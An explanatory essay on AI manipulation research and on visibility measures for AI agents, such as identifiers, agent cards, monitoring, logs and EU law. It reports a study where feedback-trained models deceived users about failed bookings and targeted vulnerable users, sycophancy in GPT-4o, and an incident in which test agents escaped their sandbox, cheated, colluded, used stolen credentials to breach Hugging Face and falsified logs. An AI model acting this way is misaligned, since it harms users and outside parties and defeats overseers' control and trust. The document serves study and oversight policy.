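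A related post, *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, argues that if manipulation doesn't require intention, the algorithm itself is the manipulator, and the company has to take precautions before releasing it. This account fits the habit-forming feed very well, but it may be too broad, because the one-step system that picks neutral posts also does so without regard to users' reasons. A definition that counts both systems as manipulative doesn't capture the difference between them that made the example worrying.

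### Ways of studying it

There are four ways to look for manipulation, depending on whether the system is already in use and whether the people are real.

| Design | System | Users | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live audit | In use | Real | The company has to give access |
| Sock puppet audit | In use | Fake accounts that researchers control | Fake accounts have no beliefs or habits to change |
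| Lab user study | Under researchers' control | Volunteers | Studies are short, and ethics forbids real harm |
| Lab simulation | Under researchers' control | Simulated | Results depend on how realistic the simulated users are |

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) screens real-world conversations with language models for replies that treat questionable beliefs as credible or make confident moral judgements for the user. This can identify possible harm without an experiment, but it doesn't show what the user would have believed without the chatbot.

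### What experiments have found since

The best evidence that manipulation can arise without a manipulative designer comes from a lab simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some users wanted encouragement for a harmful urge. Others wanted to book a trip but couldn't see that the booking tool had returned an error. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and theft, and telling users that failed bookings had gone through.

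The researchers then changed the therapy conversations so that only 2% of users rewarded bad advice. The model learned to identify those users from hints about their character and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Tests on average users could therefore miss the bad advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the training.

Two attempted fixes also had disappointing results. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the model being trained stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk customers out of making them, for instance by bringing up the weather at their destination. Adding safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data, did little to improve the therapy conversations, though it raised the model's scores on the standard tests.

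This study measures incentives directly, because the researchers controlled the feedback. Its measure of harm is rough, because another language model did much of the judging. Its evidence about intent is only suggestive. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it nearly always justified bad advice by appealing to the user's well-being, but written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. The booking task is covert by design, because it involves a hidden error.

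The results also complicate the argument about time horizons. These conversations lasted only one or two steps, and exploratory runs of up to ten steps didn't make the behaviour much worse. Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, and they may be right. Even so, a system rewarded for a user's approval doesn't need a long horizon, because flattery earns approval immediately.

A milder case affected real users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. The update had done well in automated tests and small-scale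 trials, although some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off.

OpenAI's account concerns incentives and, less directly, harm. It makes the simulation harder to dismiss, because a real developer used the same kind of feedback and saw its model change in the same direction. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so the account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. It also offers no evidence of intent.

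The largest of the 2026 experiments is a user study by Google DeepMind. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, chatted with the model or read cards arguing for one side, and then gave their opinion again. They could also act on their opinion, for example by giving up part of their payment. The model had a hidden goal in both AI groups. The researchers instructed it to use manipulative techniques with one group and not to deceive people or invent misinformation with the other.

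In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, when it was instructed to use them. Without that instruction, 8.8% did. The model often changed no more minds with the instruction than without it, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing views.

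The 8.8% figure matters most for unintended manipulation, but it needs careful interpretation. Another language model counted the cues, and an appeal to fear can be fair if the policy is dangerous. The researchers also gave the model its hidden goal, so the study can't show whether training would produce one. The study measures harm through the cues and the changes in belief and behaviour, and builds covertness into its design, but it doesn't measure incentives or intent.

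In the later paper *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) looked for persuasion inside a model using *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity as it processes text. They trained each probe on roughly 100 AI-generated conversations per category, then tested it on other conversations, including some in which one person asked another to donate to charity. The signs of persuasion clustered around the middle of the human conversations but in the last turn or two of the AI-generated ones.

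The probes take little enough compute to run over huge numbers of conversations, and they did about as well as asking a language model directly. They also made some basic mistakes. One probe treated a friendly "Have a nice day!" at the end of a failed appeal as a sign of success. More importantly, the probes detect whether someone was persuaded and by what style of argument, and neither of these is one of the four axes. Jaipersaud and colleagues suggest extending the method to manipulation, but someone would first have to choose a definition of manipulation and label examples of it.

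### Precautions and the law

Carroll and colleagues wanted three precautions: easier outside audits, better incentives for developers, and users who understand how the systems influence them. Later evidence supports all three, to different degrees. Telling users about a chatbot's purpose helps somewhat. Developers can address the cause by changing what they reward in training, but the booking experiment shows that a partial fix can easily produce a subtler version of the same problem. Audits look the most valuable, especially if auditors can examine the training conversations, because a model that targets 2% of users will pass most other tests.

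The European Union has gone further and banned some manipulation. Cohen (2023) criticised the 2021 draft of its AI Act for concentrating on subliminal techniques, meaning stimuli people can't perceive, when the power of manipulative AI lies elsewhere. The ban in Article 5 of the final Act also covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" and has applied since February 2025.

The ban covers techniques with either the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, even though the word "purposefully" seems to require intent, which would exclude most of the cases in this section. The Act's preamble also says that a provider needn't have intended significant harm. The European Commission accepts in its 2025 guidelines that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without its provider meaning it to. The law is similar in this respect to the approach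 of Carroll and colleagues, who also look at how the system behaves rather than what its designers intended. The preamble includes techniques that people notice but can't resist, so the ban doesn't depend on secrecy either.

The law is much narrower on harm. The ban applies only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, although the preamble allows for harm that builds up over time. The habit-forming feed could therefore meet the criteria of incentive, intent and covertness and still be legal, unless someone showed that the habit was likely to cause significant harm. Experiments can't easily show this, because it would be unethical to inflict such harm on volunteers. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately measured something weaker for that reason.

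## How could people find out what AI agents are doing?

A regulator can't enforce a ban on manipulation, or any other rule about AI agents, without knowing where agents are acting and for whom. The third paper, *Visibility into AI Agents*, defines *visibility* as information about who uses AI agents, where, why and how.

Chan and colleagues argue that tests before release can't provide enough information about what agents are doing, because users change a system afterwards. They may train it further, connect it to their email or bank account, or add scaffolding that lets it work through a long task. Two agents built on the same model can therefore have different powers and behave differently. So the paper focuses on agents already in use, including those a company runs only internally.

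It names five risks that call for visibility. Three are malicious use, overreliance on agents for important work, and harms that are slow and spread out. The other two come from agents dealing with each other.

Many agents may interact badly even if each works properly alone. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another in a spiral, and US share prices briefly plunged. Agents built on the same model could also share a weakness and all fail together. This looks realistic because *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that almost all of 30 prominent agents relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

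The other is that an agent may start *sub-agents* to do parts of its task, by calling copies of itself or programming new agents. Any of these can malfunction or be compromised by an attacker, and they may keep running after the original agent is stopped. In 2024, researchers had no way to determine when an agent had created a sub-agent.

### Identifiers and agent cards

An *agent identifier* is a mark on an AI agent's output that shows that an agent is involved or identifies which one. Its designers have to decide which outputs carry it, who can see it and how specific it is. On an image, the identifier can be a watermark, though a hostile user may easily remove it. In a request to a website, it can be a line of text in the header, which already contains a description of the browser. An identifier is probably more important when an agent buys something for a user than when it looks up the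 weather.

The paper briefly describes a regulator tracing an agent that runs financial scams. To illustrate with an invented case, suppose a bank receives 40 suspicious payment orders in a week. If each order is marked only as sent by an agent, the bank can apply stricter checks, but it would need a unique identifier for each agent to tell whether one agent or 40 sent them.

The identifier can also lead to an *agent card*, which describes the underlying system (such as its test results and past incidents), this instance of it (its goals, tools and permissions) and the people and companies responsible for it. In the bank's case, the card might show that the user had set the agent up to pay household bills, so transfers to 40 strangers would look wrong. The card would also name the deployer, and the regulator could ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

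The deployer attaches the identifier, and the bank sees it. Neither the identifier nor the card shows that a payment is fraudulent, and the card's accuracy depends on whoever filled it in. Chan and colleagues suggest using cryptography to prove where an agent came from, which would make identifiers harder to fake.

### Monitoring and logs

With *real-time monitoring*, software checks an agent's actions as they happen and can flag or block them. The deployer's monitor might detect that the agent began paying strangers just after reading a malicious email that the bank can't see. The bank's monitor might detect that agents from several deployers are all paying the same stranger. Either company could pause the payments until the user confirms them, much as banks already suspend accounts when they suspect fraud.

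Monitoring works best for clear rules, such as spending caps and forbidden tools. It can also flag an agent that is gaining a lot of influence, for instance by starting many sub-agents, or a group of agents whose prices move together suspiciously. But it misses anything that looks harmless at the time. The paper's example is an agent that screens, interviews and hires people for years. Each rejection might look reasonable, and the bias would show only in the overall pattern.

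*Activity logs* are stored records of an agent's inputs and outputs. They can reveal such a pattern later, but they don't stop anything by themselves. In the bank's case, the deployer's log would show what the user asked for and what the agent read before it paid, and the bank's log would show which orders arrived. Together, the logs could help an investigator work out whether the user planned a scam, an outsider hijacked the agent, or the agent malfunctioned. An identifier can't distinguish these cases, which have very different consequences for the user.

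Logs may need to be kept after an agent stops, because its effects can appear later or its user can start another agent with the same memory. But some customers don't want logs kept. When the paper came out, cloud companies were offering business customers language models without logging. Google's version kept records for 72 hours, so they would be gone if the first complaint about a payment arrived a month later. Real-time monitoring could still protect these customers, because it doesn't require anyone to keep the data, but no one could later reconstruct what it missed.

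### When users run their own agents

These measures depend on a company running the agent. But users can download a model and run an agent themselves, or combine systems from several companies so that no company sees the whole. Then there may be no deployer to attach an identifier, watch the agent or answer the regulator's questions. Chan and colleagues propose two substitutes.

The first is oversight by *compute providers*, the companies that rent out computing power. They could notice very large deployments and ask the customer to prove that visibility measures are in place. This might catch someone running a vast number of scam agents, but a single agent emptying one account would use too little computing power for the provider to notice.

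The second is for banks, websites and other services to turn away agents that don't have an acceptable identifier, which gives honest users a reason to add one. However, an agent can avoid the check by using a website as a person would. The paper suggests better tests for detecting disguised agents, or requiring proof of human identity for high-risk actions, but says that agents might forge or steal identity documents.

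Companies already disagree about whether agents should identify themselves to websites. Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon threatened legal action because Comet, an agent made by Perplexity, did not do so. Perplexity has argued that AI assistants can ignore the instructions websites publish for automated visitors because they "work just like a human assistant". That comparison has some force when one person sends an agent on one errand, but less when a service's agents could make millions of visits, because a website that has to plan for that traffic has a legitimate interest in knowing what it is.

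### The price of being able to see

If agents do people's shopping, banking and correspondence, records of the agents' activity will also show what those people do. These records may be easier to collect than records of people's own activity, since agents deal with everyone else through a few companies. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or deployers could use them for unjustified surveillance. A handful of compute providers dominate their market, so monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society.

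Refusing unidentified agents has a different drawback. If banks accept agents only from approved deployers, users have to choose one of those deployers, even if it logs far too much or its agents don't work in their language.

The main proposed remedy is to collect more information only where the risk is higher, so that an agent handling dangerous chemicals would face stricter rules than one booking a restaurant. Regulators could get statistics by default, but would get records that identify a user only if they show a compelling need or an independent adjudicator approves. Standards could start as voluntary, with free tools that let people add identifiers to agents they run themselves. Courts or regulators could also treat compliance as a reason to reduce a user's liability, instead of barring everyone who doesn't comply.

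These remedies would protect privacy and choice but reduce visibility. The paper acknowledges that scammers won't join a voluntary scheme, and they are unlikely to care about reduced liability, so the gentler versions would mostly reveal agents whose owners meant no harm. That would still be useful, because the owner of an agent that deletes the wrong emails has good reason to want it identified and stopped. The paper recommends more research on how well the measures work and how to limit the damage, rather than immediate adoption.

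### Identifiers since 2024

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) developed the first proposal a few months later. It argued that each *instance* of a system, such as one chat session, should have its own ID, much as each Boeing 747 has its own identity as well as a model number. The case was strongest for systems that make financial transactions or contact real people.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and another group of co-authors then compared agent IDs to the numbers an operating system gives running programs, which let it restrict one program without stopping the rest. They also noted that attackers could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users.

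An ID also has to be usable by whoever receives it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which anyone on the internet can refer to. The bank could learn nothing from a deployer's internal session number unless it also knew which deployer to ask.

Few products have got this far. The first AI Agent Index, by Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), found that developers shared plenty of information about what their agents could do but little about safety. Kevin Wei and Noam Kolt, who co-wrote the visibility paper, worked on both that index and its successor, which covers 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025.

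| What the 2025 index found | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
| Published details that let websites recognise them reliably | 7 |
| Identify themselves to websites much as a Chrome browser would | 6 |
| Cryptographically sign their requests to websites | 1 |
| No usage monitoring, or only notices about usage limits | 12 |
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |

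OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent is the agent that signs its requests. A website can check the signature against a published key to confirm which product sent the request, but the signature alone doesn't identify the user. Staufer and colleagues also found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. They relied on public documents, demonstrations and developers' corrections, and didn't test the agents, so a company with a blank entry may have done safety work without publishing anything about it. Developers gave substantive comments on the entries for only four of the 30 agents.

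The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to apply existing identity standards to agents. In February, NIST asked for advice in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) and received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has published a summary of the responses, but the project is still asking for comments, and its practical demonstration is only planned so far.

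### What the law requires

The EU has gone further on disclosure. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says this covers agents as well as chatbots, and that the official guidelines on the article are not binding. Providers must also mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. The European Commission (2026) said systems already on the market before August had until December 2 to comply.

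The first duty resembles the least specific kind of identifier. The duty protects people, so an agent that sends a payment order to a bank's software may not have to identify itself. The article also doesn't require a unique identifier or an agent card.

The Act's logging rules apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems must record events automatically, and organisations that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, so the rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The paper's hiring agent would eventually have to keep logs, while an agent that pays household bills probably wouldn't.

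### The Hugging Face break-in

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. Hugging Face had used an AI model on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 log entries left by what The Stack called an "unknown attacker". The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

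The attackers were OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and the agents had escaped their isolated environment and looked for ways to cheat on the test. OpenAI's security software raised an alarm on July 19. A day later, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its records, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

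Two organisations worked out what had happened by comparing logs, as the visibility paper proposed, but only after the damage was done. The server's name happened to serve as an identifier. Adding an identifier on purpose might not have helped, because OpenAI hadn't meant these agents to reach outside systems and so would have had no approved requests to label. The agents were also using other people's credentials.

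The logs also showed how the agents had coordinated and why many joined the attack. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and a copy of an unsanctioned message board that agents had used. By matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they established that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised that it was outside their task but went along to help the group.

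This is an unusually pure example of the multi-agent risk the paper describes, and it shows why logs have to be joined together. It also shows why unique identifiers are useful even inside one company. The agents had made up their own names, and METR at first mistook a leading agent's name for a phase of a project.

The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them. Many transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity, and about 7% contained entries that the agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments. There was also far too much to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that took some time to catch, and METR couldn't rule out that it had lied.

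Real-time monitoring failed because OpenAI hadn't run its monitoring software, which reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, on these tests. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI reached this conclusion after studying the incident, and an alert helps only if someone acts on it. An internal team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related outage in July didn't know what those signs meant. Their repairs happened to wipe the message board, but the tests resumed and the agents built a new board.

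OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After one of the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

The incident also exposes a weakness in the paper's starting point. Chan and colleagues wanted visibility after deployment because testing can't reveal everything, but in this case the test itself caused the harm, and the main model was never meant for release. The EU's incident-reporting rules may not cover that model either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

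Outsiders saw the records because OpenAI invited them. OpenAI chose which dates they could investigate and could redact non-public information, though METR says that nothing else important to the conclusions was removed without disclosure. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to read complete transcripts, interview staff and run the models involved. At OpenAI, it got most of the transcripts and spoke to nine researchers, but could not run the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it.
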